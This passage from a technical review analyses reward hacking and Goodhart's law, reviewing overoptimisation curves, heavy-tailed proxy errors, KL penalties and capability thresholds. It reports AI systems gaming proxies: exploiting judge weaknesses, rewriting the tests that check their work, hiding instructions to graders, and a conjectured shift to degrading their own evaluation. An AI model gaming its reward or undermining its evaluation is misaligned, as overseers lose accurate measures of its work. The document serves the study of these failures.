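Each time the path meets a new face, it bends further from the proxy's own direction, and the proxy gains less for each unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule for early stopping. The developer first decides on θ, the largest angle that could plausibly separate the proxy from the goal, and then stops as soon as

proxy gained per unit of distance < sin θ × length of the proxy's direction vector.

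Below this rate, at least one possible goal within θ of the proxy would get worse. In the padding example, θ is 53° and the threshold is 1.79. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance before the corner and 1 after it, so the rule stops optimisation at the corner, where the goal is highest on the path.

In the experiments the rule prevented every downturn, but it also reduced the true reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops when *any* goal within the angle might start to fall, and the actual goal would usually have kept rising. The developer also needs a trustworthy value of θ, because if the value is too small, the policy may end up as badly off as with no rule. The exact calculation was infeasible even for these small environments and the researchers had to approximate it, so applying the rule directly to a language model seems a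 long way off.

### Later curves in language models

Other researchers have since found the same rise and fall with different training methods, newer models and different judges, but they agree less about the formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well.

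*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) tested best-of-n on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. With some of the small proxy models, the gold score peaked and then fell as *n* grew. The paper also presents a theorem that the gold score can change direction at most once. This is too strong, although it holds if quality has a single peak when answers are ranked by proxy score. If quality were good in the top tenth of answers, poor in the top hundredth and good again in the top ten-thousandth, the gold score would rise, fall and rise again as *n* grew.

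Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how the best achievable result depends on the number of comparisons, *M*, used to train the proxy. In their theoretical model, where the quality of answers follows a normal curve, the gain has an upper limit:

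gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

σ is the spread of quality among answers, and *p* is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL term accounts for the early part of the curve. The best of *n* draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and log *n* is close to the KL divergence, so the gain at first grows in proportion to *d*. The second term is a ceiling set by the data, because a finite set of comparisons contains information about a limited number of answers.

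As *M* rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score closely followed the square root of log *M*. This growth is slow, since the 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log *M* without the square root fitted almost as well. The law describes the height of the peak, and Aouad and colleagues did not fit the decline that follows it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) refines the other half of the formula. For the best possible trade-off between reward and distance, it derives the gain in the optimised reward from the Jeffreys divergence (the sum of the KL divergences in both directions) instead of the square root of a single KL divergence.

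Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, studied a newer alternative to reward models, in which a general-purpose language model grades each answer against a written list of criteria. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions, with the cheap GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both marked answers to separate test questions. On the medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while its score from GPT-4o mini climbed to 72%. On the science questions, the score from Sonnet fell much further, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. By then every science answer ran to the length limit, and the late answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists.

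The science result that Yang and colleagues call a "collapse" was a decline of about one percentage point between checkpoints, spread over 400 steps. Someone who tested the model only at steps 200 and 600 would see what looked like a sudden drop. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a case that fits the curve in the table badly. As a model was trained to answer legal questions, its answers grew longer and gained citations and legal jargon. Between steps 15 and 45, its accuracy on 84 test cases fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL divergence rose only from about 0.001 to 0.007. That puts *d* below 0.1, where the curve would have barely begun to climb. Over the whole of training, on a larger set of 320 cases, 141 answers went from right to wrong and four went from wrong to right.

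Gao and colleagues had warned that a small but well-aimed change to a policy could greatly alter its behaviour while adding little KL, and that KL is a poor way to compare different methods. In their own experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Another possible explanation is that the software logged KL per token, as training software often does. The total for a 200-token answer would then be about 1.5 nats, which is much less surprising.

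### How far to trust the curve

The gold model is itself a proxy, so the experiments by Gao and colleagues leave out any gap between the labels and what people want. They name this as the main limitation of their work. Their gold model and proxies also shared the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have shared some errors. If both overrated long answers, the gold score would keep rising after human readers began to see a decline, and the measured peak would come too late. Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by taking their two graders from different companies. They also point out that a constant grader bias would move the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. However, errors that vary with the answers could change the shape, and Yang and colleagues accept that their stronger grader is "not ground truth".

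Averaging is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to rule out sudden change, because it can hide one. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues built a proxy that matched the goal exactly for most answers but ran in the opposite direction for those with the highest proxy scores. If this happens in the top 5%, the relation between proxy and goal changes abruptly at the 95th percentile. But the chance that best-of-n picks an answer from that region is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one answer, 51% for 14 and 90% for 45. The average goal score therefore changes gradually with *n*, and the curve does not show the boundary.

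An average over training runs can rise smoothly even when individual runs change rapidly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an AI judge a known weakness, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and trained a model against that judge. In six of eight runs the model learned to exploit the weakness, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In five of those six, the gamed behaviour then increased by at least 40% within 100 steps. An average over the six would climb gently for about 500 steps, unlike any of the individual runs. However, the runs were not repeats of a single experiment, since the weaknesses differed, and a surge over 100 steps may still be a steep slope rather than a sudden jump.

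A fitted curve may also fail outside the range of its data. The best-of-n data ended at 60,000 answers, where *d* is about 3.2, so the last two rows of the table are extrapolation. Both formulas let the goal fall without limit, which is impossible for a pass rate. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at zero and is expected to fail there. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) advises against fitting a single law to experiments that differ in their tasks, judges and measures.

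More capable models may not follow the curve at all. Some experiments have found sharp drops as models grow. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger optimiser is no more dangerous, since the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, but they tested only those two sizes. They also wrote in 2022 that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the scaling laws might break down once models could. Models that rewrite the tests meant to check their work, as some did in the Countdown-Code experiments, can already do this. Even a weak optimiser can depart from the curve if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are far more common than under a normal distribution.

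## Collapse caused by rare, large errors in the proxy

A proxy can score almost every answer correctly and still ruin a search for the best one, if the few answers it gets wrong score high enough. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains an exploit, such as a hidden instruction to the grader, and that these answers score 10 on the proxy but 0 on the goal. Every other answer has the same score on both, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between proxy and goal across all answers is 0.95, so the proxy would look good in an ordinary check.

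An honest answer practically never scores 10, so in best-of-n an exploit wins whenever one turns up among the *n* answers. Therefore

average goal = 0.999ⁿ × average highest value among n standard normal draws.

The first factor is the chance of drawing no exploit, which shrinks as *n* grows. The second is the benefit of choosing among honest answers, which grows slowly with *n*.

| Answers per prompt (n) | Chance of at least one exploit | Average proxy score | Average goal |
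|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 39% | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 2,000 | 86% | 9.1 | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 10.0 | 0.02 |

The goal peaks at about 2.3 when *n* is near 130. A developer who tried only 100 and 5,000 answers would see nearly all of the gain vanish between the two tests. But no single extra answer lowers the average by more than about 0.0015, so the curve falls steeply but does not jump. It is much steeper than the parabola that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. In their unit *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, the goal falls from its peak at 2.0 to 1% of that peak at 2.7. A parabola with its peak in the same place would have lost only 15% at 2.7.

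On a single prompt, the drop in quality is abrupt. If the developer draws answers one at a time and keeps the answer with the highest proxy score, quality climbs, perhaps to 3, and then drops to 0 at the draw that produces the first exploit. The average across prompts hides this drop because it happens at a different draw for each prompt.

### Normal errors and heavy tails

The general theory starts from the equation

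proxy = goal + error

and asks how a very high proxy score is likely to have come about. Suppose the goal follows a standard normal curve and an answer scores 10. If the error follows the same curve, the likeliest explanation is a goal of 5 and an error of 5. A goal of 0 with an error of 10 is about 70 billion times less likely. High scores are then still good news.

If the probability of an error instead falls with the fourth power of its size, an error of 10 is only 16 times rarer than an error of 5, while a goal of 5 is about 270,000 times rarer than a goal of 0. The score of 10 therefore almost certainly came from the error alone, and the answer is probably no better than average. Such an error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning the chance that it exceeds *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*.

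In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out what happens as someone selects a smaller and smaller top share of options by proxy score, assuming that the proxy's error is independent of the goal. They call the Goodhart effect *weak* if further selection becomes useless and *strong* if it does harm.

| Goal | Error | Correlation of proxy and goal among the options kept | Average goal |
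|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Falls to zero, very slowly | Keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Reaches zero | Levels off (weak) |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Turns negative | Rises, then falls back to the average of all options (strong) |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Approaches 1 | Keeps rising |

The negative correlation arises because, under a power law, the higher the minimum error an option needs, the further its error exceeds that minimum on average. If the density of errors falls with the power 3.5, errors above any large value *x* average 5*x*/3. Suppose the threshold for selection is 4. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 3, and such errors average 5, so it scores 6 on average when it passes. A worthless option needs an error of at least 4, and such errors average 6.7, so the worthless options that pass score higher on average.

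The fall in the goal, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe as sharp, is sharp when plotted against the proxy score but can be very gradual when plotted against the amount of searching required. Suppose the smallest error is 0.01 and the density falls with the same power of 3.5, which makes the correlation between proxy and goal 0.999. The goal then averages 0.99 among the top 1% of options by proxy score, 0.88 among the top one in 5,000 and 0.71 among the top one in 66,000. Among the top one in a million it averages 0.58, which is still above the 0.5 of a random choice.

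Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, reach similar conclusions for best-of-n when the goal has a maximum. With normal errors the result approaches that maximum, with exponential tails it levels off below it, and with heavy tails it returns to the average of unselected answers. In one of their calculations, half the answers are right and the errors follow Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails. The gain peaks at an *n* of only 11, but far beyond the peak, halving the remaining gain takes about eight times as many answers. So a heavy tail does not by itself produce a sudden collapse. The fall in the table of exploits is steep because the exploits all have the same frequency and all outrank every honest answer.

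Large errors can also come from a wrong assumption about how people will react. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimated how strongly past content would shape a user's tastes. They tried 100,000 settings of the algorithm, and the correlation between the designers' measure and the user's real satisfaction was 0.8. However, the setting that scored highest on the designers' measure gave a satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the setting that was best for the user.

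### Errors that depend on quality

In practice, a proxy's errors are unlikely to be independent of the goal, because the features that fool a grader are often the ones that make an answer bad. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption for two families of distributions.

In one, goal and error are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, and the goal varies more than the error (*a* > *b*). Among options with a proxy score above a high threshold *m*,

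average goal ≈ m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

This grows without limit, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options goes to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign*. The proxy stops distinguishing between the best options, but selecting on it still improves the goal. If the condition on the variances fails, the goal can fall without any heavy tail. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, for example, the fraction is −0.25, and the goal falls steadily as the threshold rises.

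In the other family, the error is heavy-tailed and its largest values occur mostly where the goal is low, so the goal falls to its minimum, zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi report that, surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. This seems to result from plotting the goal against the threshold, since fewer options pass a given threshold when the tail is lighter. The difference disappears if one plots the goal against the share of options kept, because under strict selection the average goal roughly equals that share for every tail in the family.

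Light tails offer less protection once errors depend on quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a counterexample. The goal is standard normal, and the proxy equals the goal except for mediocre answers, those with a goal between −1 and 1, where it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so the average goal never rises above 1, however strict the selection. With independent normal errors, it would rise without limit. The paper gives the limit under ever stricter selection as 0, but it is 1, because the better mediocre answers need smaller errors to reach a very high score.

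In a related result, Gui and colleagues prove that selection can do harm even when the proxy's errors are normally distributed. If the spread of the errors varies with quality, best-of-n converges on the level of quality with the widest spread. If the worst answers have the noisiest scores, a large enough search ends up worse than picking an answer at random. In one of their simulated failures, the proxy still had a rank accuracy of 0.83. This weakens the claim that the outcome depends only on the tail of the errors, because heavy-tailed errors are only one way for bad answers to reach the very top of the ranking, where the search makes its selection.

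### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers who train a model on a reward model usually try to limit the damage by penalising distance from the starting policy. Training then maximises

average proxy score − β · KL,

where the developer chooses the strength of the penalty, β. The idea is that the reward model is reliable for the kind of answers it was trained on, so a policy that stays close to its starting point should be safe.

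Kwa and colleagues prove that a limit on KL divergence from the starting policy, however small, doesn't cap the average proxy score if that score is heavy-tailed under the starting policy. The theorem covers language models, where each token is added to the text and the reward depends only on the finished answer. It doesn't require the goal and the error to be independent.

Suppose the chance of a score above *x* is 1/*x*³, so that a score above 1,000 has a chance of one in a billion. A policy that raises this chance to 1% and otherwise behaves as before gains at least 10 points of average score, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.15 nats. A policy that instead scores above a million once in 100,000 answers also gains at least 10 points, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 10 would require at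 least 50 nats.

A policy that shows "catastrophic Goodhart" still gives ordinary answers almost all the time. If the goal itself is light-tailed, its average stays about where it was before training, rather than collapsing as the name suggests. The catastrophe is that the proxy rises enormously while the goal does not improve, which a developer who watches only the proxy would miss.

The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues accept that training might not produce them, and that the proxy and the KL divergence may both grow instead, possibly with real gains in the goal. They are more pessimistic about training with a fixed limit on KL. Once a policy produces answers with huge errors, making those errors larger raises the score using less KL than improving ordinary answers does, so they expect the goal to end near its starting level. For light-tailed errors,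 they prove that steadily weakening the penalty lets the goal rise without limit, but this result does require independence, as well as a goal with no maximum.

Other penalties are harder to evade. The chi-squared divergence depends on the square of the ratio between new and old probabilities, so raising a one-in-a-billion event to 1% gives a penalty of about 100,000, compared with 0.15 under the KL divergence. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compared selection rules based on the two penalties on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,024 answers per prompt. Best-of-n and a softer rule that corresponds to a KL penalty typically improved accuracy at first and then lowered it. The chi-squared rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies a penalty based on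 the Rényi divergence for the same purpose.

The LessWrong post *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty* suggests a simpler remedy: cap how far training may multiply the odds of any action. In the example with one exploit in 1,000 answers, a tenfold cap would limit exploits to at most 1% of answers.

### Bounded scores

One objection is that scores in practice have a maximum, since tests pass or fail and graders give marks out of ten. A quantity with a maximum cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, and Kwa and colleagues themselves say that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart.

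In training with a KL penalty, a maximum score protects the goal only if the penalty is also strong. The best policy under the penalty weights each answer by exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If scores run from 0 to 1, training can therefore multiply the odds of an exploit, relative to any other answer, by at most exp(1/β). This limit is about 7 for β = 0.5 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

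Setting a maximum score does not by itself change the result of best-of-n. Gui and colleagues show that the result depends only on how the scores rank the answers. If a developer squeezes every score into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order, the same answers win, and every goal value in the table of exploits stays the same.

The exploit doesn't need a large lead in proxy score either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two are common, at 49% each. The first has a true quality of 0.9 and a proxy score of 0.62, and the second has a quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.48. The third makes up 2% of answers and has a quality of 0.4, but it scores 0.64, which is 0.02 more than the best answer. If we apply best-of-n to these numbers, average quality rises from 0.74 for a single answer to 0.84 for four or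 five, then falls to 0.58 for 50 answers and 0.41 for 200.

Collapse requires an exploit that scores strictly higher than good work, and under pass-or-fail scoring an exploit can only tie. Suppose that 1% of answers pass honestly, 0.1% pass by an exploit, and best-of-n picks at random among those that pass. As *n* grows, the share of prompts for which it picks an honest solution rises to 91% and stays there. If honest solutions are ten times rarer than exploits, that share rises only to 9%, but it still never falls. Exploits can therefore keep a search's success rate low under pass-or-fail scoring without making it collapse. Training is riskier, because an exploit can become more common once it earns a reward.

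Capping a score also has a drawback when the goal itself can take extreme values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system. If its developer clips the reward for profits and losses, the system receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Tails in real reward models

Published measurements suggest that heavy tails are not the usual problem in current reward models. Kwa and colleagues had a Llama chat model write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did the scores that a smaller reward model, based on Pythia 1.4B, gave to 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with a tail somewhat heavier than that of a normal distribution.

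They also searched directly for inputs with extreme scores. The best one they found scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, and was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. A heavy-tailed reward model should have allowed a much larger increase per nat, although their search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

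Later work supports this, with reservations. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds* also describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts, and its experiments required artificially created heavy-tailed rewards. Hsu and colleagues found tails ranging from light to heavy across 500 prompts, but their estimates do not contradict the others because they use the terms differently. Their scores run from 0 to 1, and "heavy" means that many answers score near the maximum.

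Estimates of tail shape from samples of this size are imprecise. The shape is a number that is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a heavy one. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the usual formula for the standard error of the estimate, which is about (1 + shape)/√*k*, where *k* is the number of observations above the threshold. The top 1% of 16,000 texts is 160 observations, so the standard error is at least 0.08, too large to separate an exponential tail from a slightly heavy one. The sample could also miss a rare exploit. If an exploit occurred in one text in 16,000, there would be a 37% chance that the sample didn't contain it.

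These studies also measured the tail of the scores, but the theorems about selection concern the tail of the errors. Kwa and colleagues think that light-tailed scores usually mean light-tailed errors. If so, errors independent of quality could not explain why Gao and colleagues saw performance on the goal decline under optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments most likely depended on quality, but they say OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

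Gui and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the goal directly. They tested 13 reward models on five sets of tasks with checkable answers, making 65 pairs, and used 32 answers per prompt. In 59 pairs, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct more often than the average answer. The other six pairs all involved the same set of programming tasks. With one of these six reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at *n* = 2 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at *n* = 32. With three others, it fell from the start, by 8 to 17 points.

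One of those three was a Starling model with 7 billion parameters, possibly the same one whose scores had looked normal to Kwa and colleagues. In general, the spread of the highest scores did not help predict which pairs would benefit from a limit on *n*. The accuracy of the top answers predicted it very well, but so did the reward model's ordinary accuracy in ranking answers. At least in these data, most of the dangerous proxies were also visibly poor, unlike the proxy with one exploit in 1,000.

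In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same theorems. They argue that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the full goal or, therefore, measure the tail of the errors. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular distributions. Gui and colleagues' results count against the claim for tasks with checkable answers, where failures at the top of the ranking were measurable and uncommon.

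However, a test with 32 answers per prompt is weak evidence about larger searches. A defect confined to the top share *t* of answers has little effect until *n*, the number of answers per prompt, approaches 1/*t*. An exploit in one answer in 1,000 would appear in only 3% of sets of 32, and the curve would still be rising at *n* = 32. Gui and colleagues prove that, for any number of answers tested, there is a proxy whose curve looks almost the same up to that number but whose gains disappear beyond it.

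## Switching from honest work to gaming at a threshold

An optimiser may have two ways to earn a high score, honest work and gaming, and gaming may become the better strategy only once the optimiser is capable enough. Its behaviour could then switch suddenly from honest work to gaming.

The classic evidence comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment for diabetes, and an Atari video game. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each departing from the goal in a plausible way, and varied the agents' capability, for example by changing the policy's parameter count by two to four orders of magnitude. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents did worse on the goal. In four of those five, performance on the goal fell sharply at some point as capability increased.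 The researchers called these falls phase transitions, a term from physics for changes such as freezing.

In one of the four, cars join a busy highway from an on-ramp, and the trained policy controls self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. The goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Small policies let the cars merge, but larger ones stopped a car on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the cars on the ramp stuck.

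An example with invented numbers shows why the choice is all-or-nothing. Suppose there are ten cars, one of them on the ramp. If it merges, all ten drive at an average of 25 metres per second. If it parks on the ramp, the other nine drive at 30 and the average is 27. Parking scores higher on the proxy, but it would score lower if merging slowed the traffic only to 28. The road was the same for small and large policies, so parking was presumably the higher-scoring strategy for both, and the small policies failed to find it or to carry it out.

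The diabetes case got worse gradually, without a sharp shift. The proxy was a measure of the patient's health risk, and the goal was a low expected bill, with an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Larger policies lowered the risk but raised the bill. The traffic case may have shifted sharply because a car either blocks the ramp or doesn't, whereas a policy can increase an insulin dose by any small amount.

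### How sharp the shifts were

There is little evidence for calling the change "sharp". Pan and colleagues tested each trained policy 5 or 32 times, which is enough to measure that policy well, but they report no repeated training runs at the same size and did not check whether a curve with a break fits better than a smooth one. They later labelled 10 to 23 policies per task for a detection exercise, which roughly indicates how many data points they had. Ten policies spread evenly over three orders of magnitude would each be about twice the size of the one before, which is too far apart to tell a jump from a steep slope.

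The bigger problem is that there was only one training run per size. The probability of learning to block the ramp might rise gradually with size even if single runs show an abrupt change, as in the addition and counting experiments by Zhao and colleagues. The data do support a difference in kind between a policy that merges and one that parks on the ramp, rather than a slight decline in performance.

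Sharp shifts leave little time to react, so Pan and colleagues also proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy and an unknown one and must judge whether the unknown one is misbehaving. Their simple detectors measured the distance between the actions the two policies would take. The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The scores are also imprecise because there were so few policies. Five good policies and five bad ones make 25 pairs, so misranking one pair lowers the score by four percentage points.

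*Correlated Proxies* (2024), in which Laidlaw and colleagues returned to the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulations, suggests a reason for the poor scores. Keeping a policy's actions close to a reference policy's did not prevent reward hacking. Differences in the situations the two policies ended up in were a better sign of it. A car that brakes a little longer on the ramp takes almost the same actions as before, yet the traffic ends up in a very different state. The detection task also involves policies that have already changed, and detecting a change is easier than forecasting when it will happen.

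### Effort moves to the measured task

Economists had a theory of such shifts long before anyone trained these agents. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with an American dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would give up encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure, to improve the basic skills they do measure. Teachers could do this without cheating, although the paper mentions a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers.

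In a simple version of the model, a teacher chooses an amount of effort *t*₁ for tested skills and *t*₂ for untested ones, to maximise

bonus · t₁ − C(t₁, t₂),

where C is the personal cost of the effort, minus any satisfaction from it. The result depends on how the two kinds of effort interact in C. Suppose

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 3t₁ − 3t₂.

The third term makes each kind of effort more tiring the more there is of the other, and the last two represent satisfaction. The teacher's best choice is then

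t₁ = 2 + (4/3) · bonus and t₂ = 2 − (2/3) · bonus.

Without a bonus, the teacher puts two units into tested teaching and two into untested teaching. As the bonus grows, untested teaching shrinks steadily and reaches zero when the bonus is 3. A small change in the bonus never causes a large change in the teaching.

The outcome is very different if the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes, so that the burden on the teacher depends only on their total. The teacher is then willing to divide the time as the school wishes when there is no bonus, but a bonus of even one cent makes it better for the teacher to spend every hour on the test.

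Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this case with a home-renovation contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done without any such care is worth nothing. They prove that any reward for punctuality would then draw all the contractor's attention away from the unmeasured part, so a fixed wage is best, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. They suggest this is why bonuses for finishing on time are unusual in home renovation but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily.

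The contractor's neglect is a true jump, but it comes as soon as the homeowner introduces the reward, not after months of good results.

### Partial and total neglect in AI systems

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI. The quality of a system's output has several dimensions, such as accuracy, clarity and safety, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The system has a limited budget of effort *B*, essentially computation, and divides it among the dimensions to maximise

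sum over dimensions of (weight × quality produced by the effort).

The number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the system's behaviour follows the evaluation rather than the developer's real wishes. An unmeasured dimension has the weight (1 − λ)*w*, where *w* is its importance to the developer. Measuring the dimension adds λ*r* to its weight, where *r* is the reward for it.

Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured dimensions never get more effort from the system than the developer would choose, and that they get less whenever both the system and the developer would give every dimension some effort. They present this as unavoidable for "any optimized AI agent", but the proof assumes that λ is above zero, which excludes a system that has fully absorbed the developer's wishes and so would not neglect any dimension.

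How bad the neglect gets depends on how effort turns into quality. The table shows the effort that goes to an unmeasured dimension when the only other dimension is measured. The developer values both equally, the budget is 10, and *w* and *r* are both 1.

| λ | Quality = √effort | Quality = log(1 + effort) | Quality = effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | Any split |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
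| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

With the square root, the marginal return to effort is infinite at zero effort, which economists call an Inada condition, so the system never abandons a dimension completely, however little weight it gives it. With the logarithm, that return is finite, and the neglected dimension gets no effort once λ reaches about 0.91. Effort falls to zero gradually, so the curve has a kink but no jump.

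Only the last column has a jump, at λ = 0. There every unit of effort is as productive as the one before, which Wang and Huang's assumptions exclude. The contractor was in the same situation. Karwowski and colleagues' setting has no diminishing returns either, which is why their policies could jump from one endpoint to another. As long as returns diminish everywhere, a small change in the incentives or the budget moves the best allocation only slightly. Wang and Huang correctly point out that complete abandonment strengthens their conclusion about neglect, but it does not make the neglect sudden.

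### A set-up cost turns a kink into a jump

Gaming often has a cost that honest work lacks, because someone has to find the loophole before using it. A small example shows how much difference this makes. A system divides a budget *B*, which stands for its capability, between work *e* and gaming *g*. The proxy and the goal are

proxy = 2√e + 0.5g

goal = 2√e.

After e units of work, one more unit of work adds about 1/√e to the proxy, while one more unit of gaming always adds 0.5. Work therefore adds more than gaming until e reaches 4, so the system spends a budget of up to 4 entirely on work. With a larger budget, it keeps work at 4 and puts the rest into gaming. As the budget grows, the goal rises to 4 and stays there, while the proxy keeps rising.

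Now suppose that setting up any gaming subtracts 0.5 proxy points. Pure work scores 2√B, and the best mixture of work and gaming scores 1.5 + 0.5B. Pure work stays ahead until the budget reaches 9, where both score 6. At that point the system cuts its work from 9 to 4, and the goal drops from 6 to 4.

| Budget | Goal, no set-up cost | Proxy, no set-up cost | Goal, with set-up cost | Proxy, with set-up cost |
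|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Just under 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Just over 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 7.5 |

The proxy doesn't jump at the switch, but afterwards it rises faster, by 0.5 per unit of budget instead of about 0.33, which would be easy to mistake for a sign of improvement.

If starting to game takes *c* points off the proxy score, the switch comes at a budget of (2 + √(2c))², and the goal drops by 2√(2c). Even a deduction of 0.02 produces a drop of 0.4. If the developer patches the easiest loophole and raises the deduction from 0.5 to 2, the switch moves from a budget of 9 to 16, but the goal then falls by 4 points instead of 2. The patch is still worthwhile, because the goal is higher between budgets of 9 and 16 and no lower afterwards.

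The example assumes an optimiser that compares every possible split. Training usually changes a policy in small steps, and the first small step into gaming here lowers the proxy by almost 0.5 points. A policy might therefore stay honest well past a budget of 9, until it happened to try enough gaming at once, and the switching point would vary between training runs. If the budget shrinks again, the system's behaviour depends on whether it has to set up gaming again.

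### A conjectured threshold for attacking the evaluation

Wang and Huang also conjecture a capability threshold for a more serious form of gaming, in which the system spends effort on making its own evaluation less accurate, for example by producing work that is hard to assess. The system would put all its effort into the work until its budget exceeded a critical level *B*\*, and then shift some of that effort to degrading the evaluation.

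The argument is that when the budget is small, a little more work is worth more than any finite gain from weakening the evaluation. When the budget is large, diminishing returns have made further work worth less than that gain. At some budget in between, the two must be equal.

Wang and Huang say they have not verified in general that the net benefit of degradation moves in one direction as capability grows. If it does not, a system could begin to degrade its evaluation, stop, and begin again as it became more capable.

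Wang and Huang also assume a motive for gaming without deriving it. In the formula behind their proven results, a dimension that drops out of the evaluation loses its reward, so a system that followed the formula would lose reward by hiding a dimension. Their conjecture therefore needs gaming to bring an additional benefit, which they assume grows with capability.

Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't imply a jump. It places *B*\* where the marginal benefit of degradation equals its marginal cost, and the same condition produced the kink at a budget of 4 in the example without a set-up cost. Just above such a threshold, the system would put only a little effort into degradation. A jump would require something like a set-up cost, which could arise if degradation were useless until it hid a whole dimension from the evaluator. The word "threshold" doesn't imply a jump either, since Khalaf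 and colleagues use "hacking threshold" for the top of a smooth curve.

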